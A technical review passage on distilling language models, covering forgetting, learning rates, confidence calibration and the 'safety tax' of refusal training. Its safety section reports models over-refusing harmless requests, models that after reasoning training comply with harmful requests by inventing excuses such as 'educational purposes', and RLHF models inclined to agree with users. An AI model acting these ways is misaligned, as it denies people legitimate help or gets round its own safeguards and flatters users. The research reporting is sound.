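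Both favourable studies had found the same danger. In Hübotter and colleagues' study, training eventually diverged when the teacher was always identical to the student. The student's score on LiveCodeBench peaked at 36.1% in that setup, against 48.8% with a fixed teacher and 49.3% with a teacher that moved 1% of the way toward the student at each step.

Some losses occurred with fixed teachers, so a teacher that updates quickly can't explain them. They seem to depend more on how long training lasted and which abilities the model had beforehand. Hübotter and colleagues stopped after one task, and SDPO in *Denser ≠ Better* looked equally good after one or two tasks. SDFT kept earlier abilities through three stages, but its demonstrations didn't include long solutions to hard mathematics problems, and its main tests used a model that doesn't reason at length. None of the four studies changed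 one of these features while holding the others constant.

### One method, several teachers

In *OPDArena* (October 2026), Xu, Ye and colleagues trained five Qwen base models on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using SFT, RLVR and on-policy distillation from several kinds of teacher. They then measured how performance changed on five mathematics tests and seven other tests covering knowledge, common sense, reasoning and instruction following.

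Two teachers were copies of the student's base model that had already learned the mathematics, one through RLVR and the other through SFT. A third was a larger base model without any post-training. The fourth was the student's base model with a worked solution in its prompt. The table gives the change in percentage points from the base model, first on mathematics and then on the other tests, averaged over two runs.

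| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −2.42 / −0.95 | +9.79 / −4.50 | +14.93 / −2.88 | +16.00 / −2.83 |
| RLVR | +5.15 / +1.03 | +6.48 / +0.23 | +10.03 / +0.66 | +14.07 / +0.75 |
| Distillation from the RLVR copy | +6.08 / +1.39 | +6.17 / −0.24 | +10.84 / +0.01 | +14.16 / +0.75 |
| Distillation from the SFT copy | −3.68 / −0.21 | +2.21 / −2.72 | +8.88 / −2.15 | +13.02 / −4.14 |
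| Distillation from Qwen3-14B base | +2.76 / −0.94 | −0.76 / −1.29 | +1.27 / +0.20 | +0.24 / −1.05 |
| Distillation from itself with a worked solution | −1.29 / −0.11 | −0.62 / −0.47 | +1.05 / +0.01 | −3.01 / −0.05 |

Every distillation run trained the student on text it had written itself, at the same learning rate as RLVR (0.000001). On Qwen3-8B, the change in scores outside mathematics still ranged from a gain of 0.75 points to a loss of 4.14, so training on the student's own text is not enough to prevent forgetting. A student taught by the RLVR copy kept its abilities about as well as the RLVR copy did, but a student taught by the SFT copy lost 1.31 points more than its teacher had.

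Distillation from a worked solution hardly changed scores on the other tests, but it didn't teach the models much mathematics either, so this is weak evidence that the method preserves earlier abilities. Base models may also be poor at using a solution in their prompt, which would make them poor teachers.

There could be losses on individual tests that don't show up in the averages. The students also started as base models, and a developer who starts from a model already trained as an assistant could see larger losses from the same training.

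### Change outside the trained subject

Xu and colleagues also measured how much each method changed the models' predictions. They used the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a relative of KL divergence that doesn't depend on the order of the two distributions:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

where m is the average of p and q. If a model's probabilities for two possible tokens go from 50% and 50% to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.10. The researchers compared each trained model with its base model on the same stretches of text, separately for mathematics and for the other tests, and took the ratio:

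ρ = change on the other tests ÷ change on mathematics

A low ratio means training changed mostly what it was meant to change. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, with the divergences multiplied by 100.

| Training | Change, mathematics | Change, other tests | ρ | Points gained or lost, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.92 | 2.95 | 0.43 | −2.83 |
| RLVR | 3.46 | 0.23 | 0.07 | +0.75 |
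| Distillation from the RLVR copy | 3.79 | 0.28 | 0.07 | +0.75 |
| Distillation from the SFT copy | 6.67 | 2.57 | 0.39 | −4.14 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-14B base | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.99 | −1.05 |

Across all the models, forgetting was more consistently related to change on the other tests than to change on mathematics. This qualifies the law that Shenfeld and colleagues proposed, which uses only the change on the new task. For example, of the two students in the table that learned from post-trained copies, the student of the SFT copy changed less than twice as much on mathematics as the student of the RLVR copy, but about nine times as much on the other tests.

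The ratio is better understood as side effects per unit of intended change, and by itself it doesn't predict how much a model forgets. The student of the larger base model has by far the highest ratio, but it lost only a quarter as much as the student of the SFT copy because its predictions changed so little overall. To assess forgetting, a developer can measure the change outside the subject directly or run the tests.

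### Why a stronger teacher can cause more forgetting

Distillation can make a student worse even when the teacher scores higher both in mathematics and outside it. The base version of Qwen3-8B scores 31.3% on the mathematics tests and 51.4% on the others, compared with 26.1% and 49.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. After distillation from Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B fell to 24.2% and 47.1%. When the teacher was instead a copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained with RLVR, the student reached 32.3% and 49.6%, even though that teacher was weaker than Qwen3-8B outside mathematics.

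Xu and colleagues explain this by separating what a teacher adds into two parts. If p₀ is the student's base model, q₀ the larger base model and q the larger model after training on mathematics, then for any token

ln(q/p₀) = ln(q₀/p₀) + ln(q/q₀)

If the three models assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to a token, the log of the ratio between the last and the first is ln 3, or about 1.10. Of that, 0.69 comes from the difference between the two base models and 0.41 from the training on mathematics. A teacher without post-training supplies only the difference between base models, which includes habits of wording unrelated to mathematics. To imitate those habits, the student has to change weights that it also uses for other tasks.

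To test this, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B five teachers built from Qwen3-8B. For two of them, they applied only the change from post-training, q/q₀, to the student's base probabilities. In the example, post-training raised the token's probability from 0.4 to 0.6 in the teacher, so the student's base probability of 0.2 would become 0.2 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.3 before rescaling. The results are from step 120, while the main runs lasted 780 steps.

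| Teacher | Mathematics | Other tests | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger base model | +1.01 | +0.31 | 0.64 |
| Larger model after SFT | +1.87 | −1.92 | 0.22 |
| Only the change made by SFT | +1.99 | −0.88 | 0.16 |
| Larger model after RLVR | +12.49 | −0.23 | 0.14 |
| Only the change made by RLVR | +14.70 | −0.19 | 0.14 |

Removing the difference between the base models more than halved the forgetting caused by the SFT teacher, as the explanation predicts. It had almost no effect with the RLVR teacher, which caused little forgetting either way. Imitating a larger model is therefore not always harmful, and how the teacher learned mathematics mattered more than its size.

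SFT teachers also pass on habits that interfere with learning. The teachers had learned from their training data to begin answers with words such as "Okay" and "Alright", but the student almost never began that way. When the researchers ignored the teacher's score for the first token of each answer, the student's mathematics score rose by an average of 3.36 points across the five models, while no model's average on the other tests changed by more than 0.53 points. SDFT's students sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, and its developers also fixed this by ignoring the first few tokens.

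### The learning rate

The size of each update can matter more than whether the student or the teacher generates the training text. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tested this in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* by changing one factor at a time. They distilled 7B and 8B teachers into students of 1B to 1.5B parameters on medical questions, science questions and the Countdown puzzle. They varied the source of the text (student or teacher), the loss (forward or reverse KL) and the learning rate (0.00001 or 0.00005).

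For the Llama students, the average score on seven tests outside the task changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate. At the higher rate it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of the KL direction and whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. When the researchers tried several learning rates on Countdown, the students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison. With forward KL, the students reached 71 to 73% on the trained tasks at both rates, so they didn't need the higher rate to learn.

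Experiments that compare SFT with reinforcement learning often use different learning rates for the two, which seriously challenges the idea that on-policy text protects old abilities. This doesn't overturn the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, who tried overlapping ranges of learning rates. Off-policy distillation is gentler than ordinary SFT, because the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible token instead of treating one written answer as the only right one.

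KL direction mainly affected how well the students learned. The training signal for raising a token's score is proportional to

forward KL: τ − π

reverse KL: π × [ln(τ/π) + KL(π ‖ τ)]

where π is the student's probability for the token and τ the teacher's. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives one of them 1% where the teacher gives it 60%. The signal is 0.59 under forward KL and 0.05 under reverse KL, so the student picks up an unfamiliar token about twelve times as fast under forward KL. Students trained with reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% on the trained tasks and did best on their own text.

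Reverse KL on the student's own text did preserve existing behaviour better in one case. When Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish, students trained this way mostly kept answering in English, while those trained in the other three ways switched almost completely to Spanish. Training on the student's own text also helped with harder versions of Countdown, under both KL directions.

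These runs lasted only 150 steps, the students were small, and the teachers' answers averaged only 94 to 135 tokens. In a test on longer mathematics answers, with one run per setting, the learning rate still determined how much the students forgot, but on-policy text with reverse KL gave the best mathematics score.

The students in *OPDArena* all trained at the same learning rate, so the rate can't explain the differences among them. It could explain some of the differences among their teachers, because the SFT teachers trained at ten times the rate of the RLVR teachers. An SFT teacher trained at a lower rate might have forgotten less, and so might its students, but Xu and colleagues didn't try one.

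## Does distillation keep a model's confidence honest?

A distilled student can keep its old abilities and still misjudge how often it is right. The risk is clearest in self-distillation, where the teacher's prompt contains a worked solution that the student doesn't see. If both models state their confidence after each answer, the student learns the teacher's confidence along with its reasoning. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang et al.) argues that this makes distilled models overconfident. It proposes a remedy and claims that this avoids the loss of accuracy under RLCR, which rewards correctness and calibration together.

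### Why copied confidence is too high

Suppose a student answers a question correctly on 40% of its attempts, and its teacher is the same model with the solution in its prompt, which is right 95% of the time. The teacher is calibrated if it states 95% confidence, but a student that learns to write "95%" is overconfident by 55 points, because it has to answer without the solution. The student's Brier score is then 0.4 × 0.05² + 0.6 × 0.95² = 0.54, compared with 0.24 if it stated 40%.

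Distillation transfers reasoning better than confidence. A good reasoning step is still good when the student writes it, but the teacher's 95% confidence is accurate only for a model that has the solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, borrows a rule from robotics that applies here: privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see in use, and harmful if it has to presuppose or memorise it.

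Training also makes the student more accurate, so distillation, like RLVR, can raise stated confidence and still narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

The teacher's certainty in these experiments also had a simpler source. In SDFT, which shows the teacher a demonstration, the demonstration ended with the line "Confidence: 1.0", and the teacher could copy that number without assessing the answer. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, the source of the chemistry set-up, used demonstrations written by GPT-4o and kept only those that reached the right answer.

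### What the three propositions prove

Zhang and colleagues' first proposition assumes that the privileged context helps predict whether the answer will be right, even when the question is already known. Under that assumption, no rule that uses only the question can reproduce the teacher's chance of success. Suppose half the possible contexts give the teacher a 70% chance and the other half give it a 10% chance. The best prediction from the question alone is the average, 40%, which is off by 30 percentage points in either case, so its mean squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. In the proof, this average is also the student's own success rate.

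Another proposition is that if the context carries information about which answer the model will write, the answers vary less, on average, with the context than without it. Suppose that without the context, a model chooses evenly between two answers, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If each context tilts the choice to 90:10 in one direction or the other, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation makes the student artificially certain, which they call entropy collapse.

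The last of these assumes that the contexts are helpful, so the teacher succeeds at least as often as the student on every question and more often on some. Its conclusion, that the teacher's success rate overestimates the student's on average, nearly restates that assumption.

These propositions describe different teachers. The proof about prediction requires a teacher whose success rate, averaged over contexts, equals the student's 40%. The proof about helpful contexts requires a higher average, such as 95%. In that case, the best prediction of the teacher's success from the question alone is 95%. The student should still report 40%, but that follows directly from the definition of calibration.

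The entropy result also doesn't prove that the student becomes more certain. Suppose the teacher favours answer A by 90:10 in half the contexts and B by 90:10 in the other half, and the student can't see which context applies. The student with the lowest average reverse KL still gives each answer a 50% chance. *PAST* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a model must write a string of identical bits. A student that flips a coin for each of ten bits succeeds 2 times in 1,024. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's attempt and writes that bit at every position, so it always succeeds. But the student can't predict that bit, so training with forward KL leaves the student unchanged.

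Training often supplies the same solution each time a question comes up, which could well concentrate the student's probability on fewer answers. *DOPD* (2026) reports entropy collapse in experiments where only the teacher or only the student had extra information. Performance in those experiments rose slightly early in training and later declined. Collapse is therefore a real risk, though it is not mathematically inevitable.

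### Overwriting the stated confidence

The proposed remedy, CaOPD (Calibration-Aware On-Policy Distillation), takes the reasoning from the teacher and the confidence from the student's own record. For each training question:

1. The student answers eight times without the solution, and a program checks the answers. If three are right, the success rate is 0.375.
2. The student writes an answer and states its confidence, say 0.95. The program overwrites that number with 0.375.
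3. The program makes the same change in the teacher's prompt, where the solution may end with "Confidence: 1.0".
4. Both models assign probabilities to the tokens of the revised answer, and the usual reverse KL update moves the student towards the teacher.

The teacher now has 0.375 in its prompt and tends to repeat it, so the student learns to state it too. Because the stated confidence comes after the reasoning, changing the confidence doesn't alter the text that precedes any reasoning token. The changed number in the teacher's prompt could still affect how the teacher scores the reasoning, but Zhang and colleagues treat this as negligible. The program recalculates success rates during training, so the target rises as the student improves.

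Calibration depends on how many answers are sampled per question. With one answer, the confidence target can only be 0 or 1, and the model stayed overconfident in the tests. Eight answers allow nine possible targets, and sampling more than eight helped little. Accuracy stayed level from one answer to 32. SDPO, which shows the teacher feedback or a successful attempt, already samples several answers per question, so CaOPD can reuse them. With SDFT, CaOPD needs extra samples.

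One weakness is that the target is the success rate on a question, so every answer to that question gets the same target. In the example, all eight answers get 0.375, including the three right ones. *CALIBER* (2026) considers a success rate appropriate for confidence stated before answering, and the correctness of the individual answer appropriate for confidence stated afterwards. CaOPD uses the success rate even though the model states its confidence after answering. The model can learn from this target which questions are hard, but not which of several answers to the same question is wrong.

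### Comparison with calibration rewards

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions ("science") and on choosing and calling software functions ("tool use"). CAR (Calibration-Aware Reward) is another method that adds a calibration penalty to the reward. CaOPD here means the version built on SDPO. Each cell gives accuracy, then expected calibration error (ECE).

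| Training | Qwen3-8B, science | Qwen3-8B, tool use | Olmo-3-7B, science | Olmo-3-7B, tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.0% / 0.587 | 64.7% / 0.324 | 33.8% / 0.492 | 54.4% / 0.367 |
| GRPO | 74.5% / 0.169 | 65.7% / 0.304 | 59.7% / 0.353 | 68.4% / 0.286 |
| RLCR | 65.8% / 0.143 | 61.9% / 0.175 | 53.4% / 0.229 | 60.6% / 0.214 |
| CAR | 61.6% / 0.151 | 60.2% / 0.181 | 50.8% / 0.243 | 58.4% / 0.230 |
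| SDPO | 80.6% / 0.157 | 66.2% / 0.298 | 63.0% / 0.286 | 68.0% / 0.314 |
| CaOPD | 80.3% / 0.141 | 70.9% / 0.133 | 64.0% / 0.241 | 67.6% / 0.180 |

The paper's best-supported result is that CaOPD lowered SDPO's ECE in all four cases and never reduced accuracy by more than half a point.

RLCR scored 3.8 to 8.7 points below GRPO. It still improved on the starting model in three of the four cases, but in Qwen3-8B's tool use it finished 2.8 points below the starting model. That drop could be chance, because the starting models' scores are consistent with a test of 68 tasks, on which 2.8 points is about two tasks.

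With Qwen3-8B, CaOPD beats RLCR by 14.5 points on science questions, but the calibration method doesn't account for all of that lead. Even without calibration, SDPO beat GRPO by 6.1 points. When Zhang and colleagues built CaOPD on SDFT instead of SDPO, it scored only 50.0% in science, well below RLCR.

RLCR and CaOPD differ less in calibration than in accuracy. On science questions, their ECE was almost the same with Qwen3-8B, and RLCR's was slightly lower with Olmo. CaOPD had the better Brier score in all four cases, partly because it was more accurate. It was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On science questions with Olmo, CaOPD gave a right answer strictly higher confidence than a wrong one 65% of the time, compared with 52% for RLCR.

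Other teams' results are a reason for caution about the size of the tax, because the differences between set-ups are larger than most of the taxes in the table. In *SIPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B reached at most 63.4% on chemistry with GRPO, below the RLCR score in the table. Olmo-3-7B reached 80.0% with SDPO, 17 points above Zhang and colleagues' figure. Hübotter and colleagues found SDPO more than ten points ahead of GRPO on chemistry with Olmo, compared with 3.3 in the table. Zhang and colleagues also list three learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.00002, without saying which methods used which.

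CaOPD needs a way to check answers. Zhang and colleagues tried replacing the checker with a measure of how often the student's answers agreed with one the teacher wrote while it could see the privileged context. In the SDFT version on Qwen3-8B, this raised ECE only from 0.266 to 0.271 in science and from 0.228 to 0.240 in tool use. But that teacher had seen a correct demonstration, so the test doesn't show that the method works when nobody knows the right answer.

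### Did ordinary distillation increase overconfidence?

The figures in Zhang and colleagues' paper show the opposite of their claim that standard self-distillation widened the gap between confidence and accuracy in almost all settings. The table gives average stated confidence, with its excess over accuracy in brackets.

| Model and task | Starting model | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
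| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7% (+58.7) | 97.2% (+48.1) | 93.5% (+12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1% (+32.4) | 99.6% (+32.0) | 97.3% (+31.1) |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 83.1% (+49.3) | 88.2% (+43.0) | 94.9% (+31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1% (+36.7) | 98.1% (+30.5) | 98.5% (+30.5) |

Confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose more, so the gap shrank in all eight. (The figures aren't fully consistent. ECE can't be smaller than the average gap, yet Olmo's science ECE after SDPO is 0.286 and its gap is 0.319.)

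GRPO is a useful control because it has no teacher with access to a solution, yet its ECE was higher than SDPO's in three of the four cases. Much of the remaining overconfidence could therefore arise without a privileged teacher, and the starting models were already very overconfident.

SDFT on tool use did the clearest damage. Afterward, Qwen3-8B stated almost 100% confidence every time, and the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%. That chance also fell for Olmo after SDFT in science, but it rose in the other six comparisons.

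Zhang and colleagues also tested 12 commercial and open-weight models from early 2026 or before on the chemistry questions, and describe a "scaling law of miscalibration". Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 71.9% of the questions correctly, with an average stated confidence of 99.7%. But Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy and average stated confidence were both 83.8%, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. The companies' training methods aren't public, so this comparison can't link the overconfidence to distillation.

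Better evidence comes from a single model family, Qwen3. At every size from 0.6B to 32B, SDFT left stated confidence close to 100%, while under CaOPD it rose with accuracy. CaOPD sometimes overcorrected, as with the 0.6B model, which was right about 58% of the time although its stated confidence was about 30%.

### Training on a second task

Zhang and colleagues trained models on one task and then the other to see whether calibration survives further training. They report that "calibration forgetting" occurs with SDFT and that CaOPD prevents it. The table gives accuracy, then ECE, for the SDFT-based versions.

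| Test and method | Trained on the tested task only | Trained on the other task only | Other task first, then the tested task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen science, SDFT | 49.1% / 0.486 | 36.7% / 0.599 | 46.2% / 0.513 |
| Qwen science, CaOPD | 50.0% / 0.266 | 44.3% / 0.358 | 48.6% / 0.126 |
| Qwen tool use, SDFT | 67.6% / 0.321 | 66.2% / 0.329 | 64.7% / 0.352 |
| Qwen tool use, CaOPD | 70.6% / 0.228 | 64.7% / 0.307 | 66.2% / 0.253 |
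| Olmo science, SDFT | 45.2% / 0.429 | 32.9% / 0.574 | 42.9% / 0.500 |
| Olmo science, CaOPD | 44.8% / 0.176 | 38.1% / 0.371 | 42.4% / 0.147 |
| Olmo tool use, SDFT | 67.6% / 0.304 | 50.0% / 0.381 | 69.1% / 0.294 |
| Olmo tool use, CaOPD | 72.1% / 0.177 | 54.4% / 0.320 | 67.6% / 0.285 |

The last column shows how well a model learns calibration on a new task after training on another. It doesn't measure forgetting, because each model took the test for its most recent task rather than the earlier one. CaOPD did better than SDFT by ECE in all four cases. On Olmo's tool use, though, the difference was small and CaOPD's Brier score was worse (0.331 against 0.294), because the model had become underconfident. Its stated confidence averaged 42.7%, but it was right 67.6% of the time.

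Qwen's calibration appears worse after SDFT mostly because its accuracy fell. In both tasks, accuracy was 2.9 points lower after the two-stage training and ECE was about 3 points higher, while stated confidence hardly changed.

Calibration carried over to an unfamiliar task much better in one direction than the other (middle column). Training Qwen on tool use with CaOPD lowered its ECE on science from 0.587 to 0.358. Training it on science lowered its ECE on tool use only slightly, from 0.324 to 0.307, and it stated 95.4% confidence there.

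### Is it the distillation or the separate target?

Overwriting the confidence also works in plain supervised fine-tuning. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang et al., 2026) had Qwen3-14B answer factual questions, overwrote the confidence in its answers, and used SFT to train the base version of the model on the result. On three unfamiliar question sets, the trained model's ECE was 0.113, compared with 0.542 for the original model. The same training without the overwriting gave an ECE of 0.522, with a difference in accuracy of less than a point, so nearly all the improvement in ECE came from overwriting the confidence.

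Their number came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether the answer is right. When they trained on success rates instead, the kind of target that CaOPD uses, ECE on the unfamiliar sets was 0.227. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the original model's ECE was 0.085. Training on success rates raised it to 0.109, while training on the probe's estimates lowered it to 0.023. Success rates were more accurate than the probe's estimates on the training questions, but Xi and colleagues suggest that they vary for reasons the model's activations don't reflect, so a student can memorise them but can't apply them to new questions. Neither target helped with mistakes that the model makes consistently.

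Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, explain why a reward may struggle where overwriting succeeds. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the numbers a model actually writes, and before training fewer than 5% of the confidences in their models' answers were below 50%. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on a question, but states 90% confidence in 99 answers out of 100 and 30% in the other one. The average squared error is 0.57 when it states 90% and 0.21 when it states 30%. The push towards 30% is the probability of stating it times its advantage, which is how far its error falls below the model's average, or 0.01 × 0.36 ≈ 0.004. If the model stated each number half the time, the push would be 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, about 25 times as strong. In SFT, the training text supplies the rare number, so the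 model doesn't have to write it first.

One study used SFT to train Qwen3-8B on its own answers, replacing each stated confidence with a target like DCPO's: the average of the model's success rate on the question and the answer's correctness (1 or 0). The loss included the reasoning only for correct answers, so the model learned to be less confident in its wrong answers without learning to reproduce them. Across eight mathematics tests, ECE fell from 0.344 to 0.142 and accuracy from 59.3% to 58.5%. Running RLCR afterwards raised accuracy to 67.2% and lowered ECE to 0.086. RLCR without SFT first reached 65.3% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for plain RLVR, so it had no accuracy tax in this comparison.

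These results, together with DCPO's separate rewards, suggest that most of the improvement in calibration comes from giving confidence its own target. Distillation is one way to supply that target. Zhang and colleagues compared CaOPD only with combined rewards, so their experiments don't show whether the improvement comes from the separate target or from distillation itself. A direct test would train the answers with GRPO and the confidence with CaOPD's overwritten numbers on the same chemistry questions.

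However, training a model for calibration can weaken its other abilities even without reinforcement learning. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models for calibration in a different sense, so that when asked for random numbers they would produce the right spread. Some of the models became worse at arithmetic reasoning.

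*Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the Salesforce team, drops the confidence target. It has the model predict whether its answer will pass the check, and doubles the weight of the update when the prediction is wrong. Its results for plain SDPO are further evidence that self-distillation doesn't always worsen overconfidence. Among answers that the model expected to pass, the share that failed fell from 75.3% to 34.2% during science training and from 77.7% to 40.7% during tool-use training, though rising accuracy alone would lower this share. With the extra weighting, the share ended at 23.9% in science and 33.6% in tool use. With random weighting, used as a control, it ended at 33.3% and 36.3%, so the predictions clearly mattered in science but made less difference in tool use.

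Nearly all of this evidence comes from teachers that are copies of the student. A separate, stronger teacher could create a similar gap simply by being right more often. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that replacing the ordinary loss for this kind of distillation raised accuracy and lowered ECE on MATH500, so the choice of loss can affect calibration even without privileged context. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that in long agent tasks, small errors accumulate and lead the student into situations its teacher rarely encounters, where the teacher's confidence may be too high for the student. On-policy distillation trains the student in those situations, but the survey found no study of whether this makes its confidence more accurate.

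## Can safety training be added without losing ability?

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, resist manipulation and tell the truth. Researchers call the ability lost in this training a "safety tax" and usually measure it against the model before that training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which describes a way to teach safety with verifiable rewards, defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from that earlier model, or zero if there is no drop. But a model can score lower either because it can no longer solve a problem or because it declines to try.

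### Distilling a good prompt

In 2021, Askell and colleagues found a way to make a model behave as if it had read a long prompt. Their prompt was 4,600 words of fictional conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. It improved the models' behaviour, but it left only about 1,500 tokens of their 8,192-token window for anything else. To train its effect into the weights, they minimised

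KL(π₀(x | c) ‖ π(x))

where c is the prompt, x is ordinary text, π₀ is the original model and π is the model in training. The teacher reads the prompt before the text. The student reads only the text and learns to give each next token the probability the teacher gives it.

Fine-tuning a model on a prompt has a different effect from putting the prompt in its context. If the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, a model with the list in its context predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on the list becomes more likely to predict such lists but doesn't start at 64.

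This method, called context distillation, is an early form of self-distillation with privileged context. Unlike most of the 2026 methods, it was off-policy, because the training text mixed pretraining data with questions from Stack Exchange. The prompted 52B model was the teacher for students of every size, so only the 52B student learned from a copy of itself.

On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the distilled models scored slightly lower than the originals, and the loss didn't depend much on model size. Changing the format of the passages affected scores far more. Askell and colleagues found that the prompt made small models worse at coding, but they report no coding scores for the distilled models. People preferred the prompted models to the distilled ones about 53% of the time, so distillation may have lost a little of the prompt's benefit. The prompt was a mild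 form of safety training, since it contained no examples of refusing a dangerous request.

### Teaching reasoning models to refuse

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found much larger losses. They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that another team had made from a Qwen 32B instruction model, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals, using two kinds of data. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, a larger reasoning model wrote long reasoning for each question before declining.

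The table gives accuracy in per cent, then the share of harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

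Training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points, more than reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points but removed only about half of the harmful answers. All of this training was SFT, so safety training can greatly reduce accuracy even without reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later work.

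The results varied with the starting model. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only one point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written its training data. But harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. On LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by eight points without making the model any safer.

Short reasoning doesn't always cause a large loss of ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and ability. DirectRefusal's reasoning was short, but it was also identical in every example, and its data included no harmless questions to answer.

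### Lost ability or refusal?

Suppose a model solves 90% of the problems on a math test. After safety training, it refuses a fifth of them and still solves 90% of the rest. Its score falls to 72%, although it is as good at math as before. Counting the refusals would reveal this, but Huang and colleagues don't report how many test questions their models refused.

The scores suggest that refusals don't fully explain the DirectRefusal losses. If refusals alone had caused them, and the model had refused easy and hard problems equally often, it would have refused about 40% of GPQA, 47% of MATH500 and 67% of AIME. GPQA's biology and chemistry questions seem the most likely to resemble dangerous requests, yet GPQA had the smallest proportional loss. AIME, where long reasoning helps most, had the largest. More likely, the model learned to stop reasoning after a sentence or two. If so, making it reason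 at length again might recover much of its score, but the researchers didn't test this.

As with early RLHF models, ordinary benchmarks can miss excessive refusals. A later comparison in *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that STAR-1, an SFT method, lowered a 7B model's average reasoning score by only 0.4 points and slightly raised its GPQA score. But in two tests of excessive refusal, the share of harmless requests the model refused rose from 1.4% to 29%.

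### When other training weakens safety

Reasoning training can also make a model less safe. Huang and colleagues report that the share of harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4% when Qwen was trained into s1.1-32B. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* looked for the cause by training base models on two sets of solutions to about 20,000 mathematics problems. One set included the teacher's long reasoning, and the other had only the final write-up.

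Training on the long reasoning improved Qwen3-14B-Base from 14.7% to 66.0% on the 2024 AIME and from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA. Training on the write-ups alone raised the scores to only 17.0% and 48.3%. But the long reasoning also made this model and two others much more likely to comply with harmful requests, while the write-ups alone increased compliance much less. Both training sets had the same problems and final solutions, so the mathematics itself can't explain the difference.

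After training on long reasoning, the models often justified complying, for example by deciding that a request was for educational purposes. A rule-based search found such excuses in 67% of responses, compared with 31% after training on write-ups and 6% before training. Longer responses give the search more text to match, so these figures may exaggerate the difference. The researchers suggest that the models have learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including their own refusals.

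*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models, concludes that both post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety.

Training on human preferences doesn't improve every aspect of trustworthiness either. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained three Pythia models (1.4B to 6.9B) and Llama-7B on Bai and colleagues' data about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used SFT first, then either PPO or DPO. Averaged over the models and both methods, the results relative to the models before SFT were:

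- **Ethics:** the models failed to recognise wrongdoing about 31% less often.
- **Toxicity:** there was almost no change.
- **Stereotypes:** agreement with biased statements rose by 150%.
- **Truthfulness:** accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25%.
- **Privacy:** leaks of personal information rose by 12%.

These are relative changes, not percentage points. SFT, rather than reinforcement learning, caused most of the change in stereotypes and truthfulness.

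The ethics result may reflect a greater readiness to say "yes" rather than better moral judgement. Every action in that test was wrong, and the models had to say whether it was against human morality, so "yes" was always correct. In the stereotype test, the models had to say whether they agreed with a biased statement, so "yes" was always the bad answer. A model that said "yes" more often would therefore do better on the ethics test and worse on the stereotype test. Li and colleagues suggest that the training made models more inclined to agree with users. Adding ethical cases where the right answer is "no" would help separate the two explanations.

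### A cautious copy as teacher

If SFT on refusals damages reasoning, a developer could instead distil safety from the model's own more cautious behaviour. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, called OPSA. The teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model, prompted to be safe on harmful requests and helpful on harmless ones.

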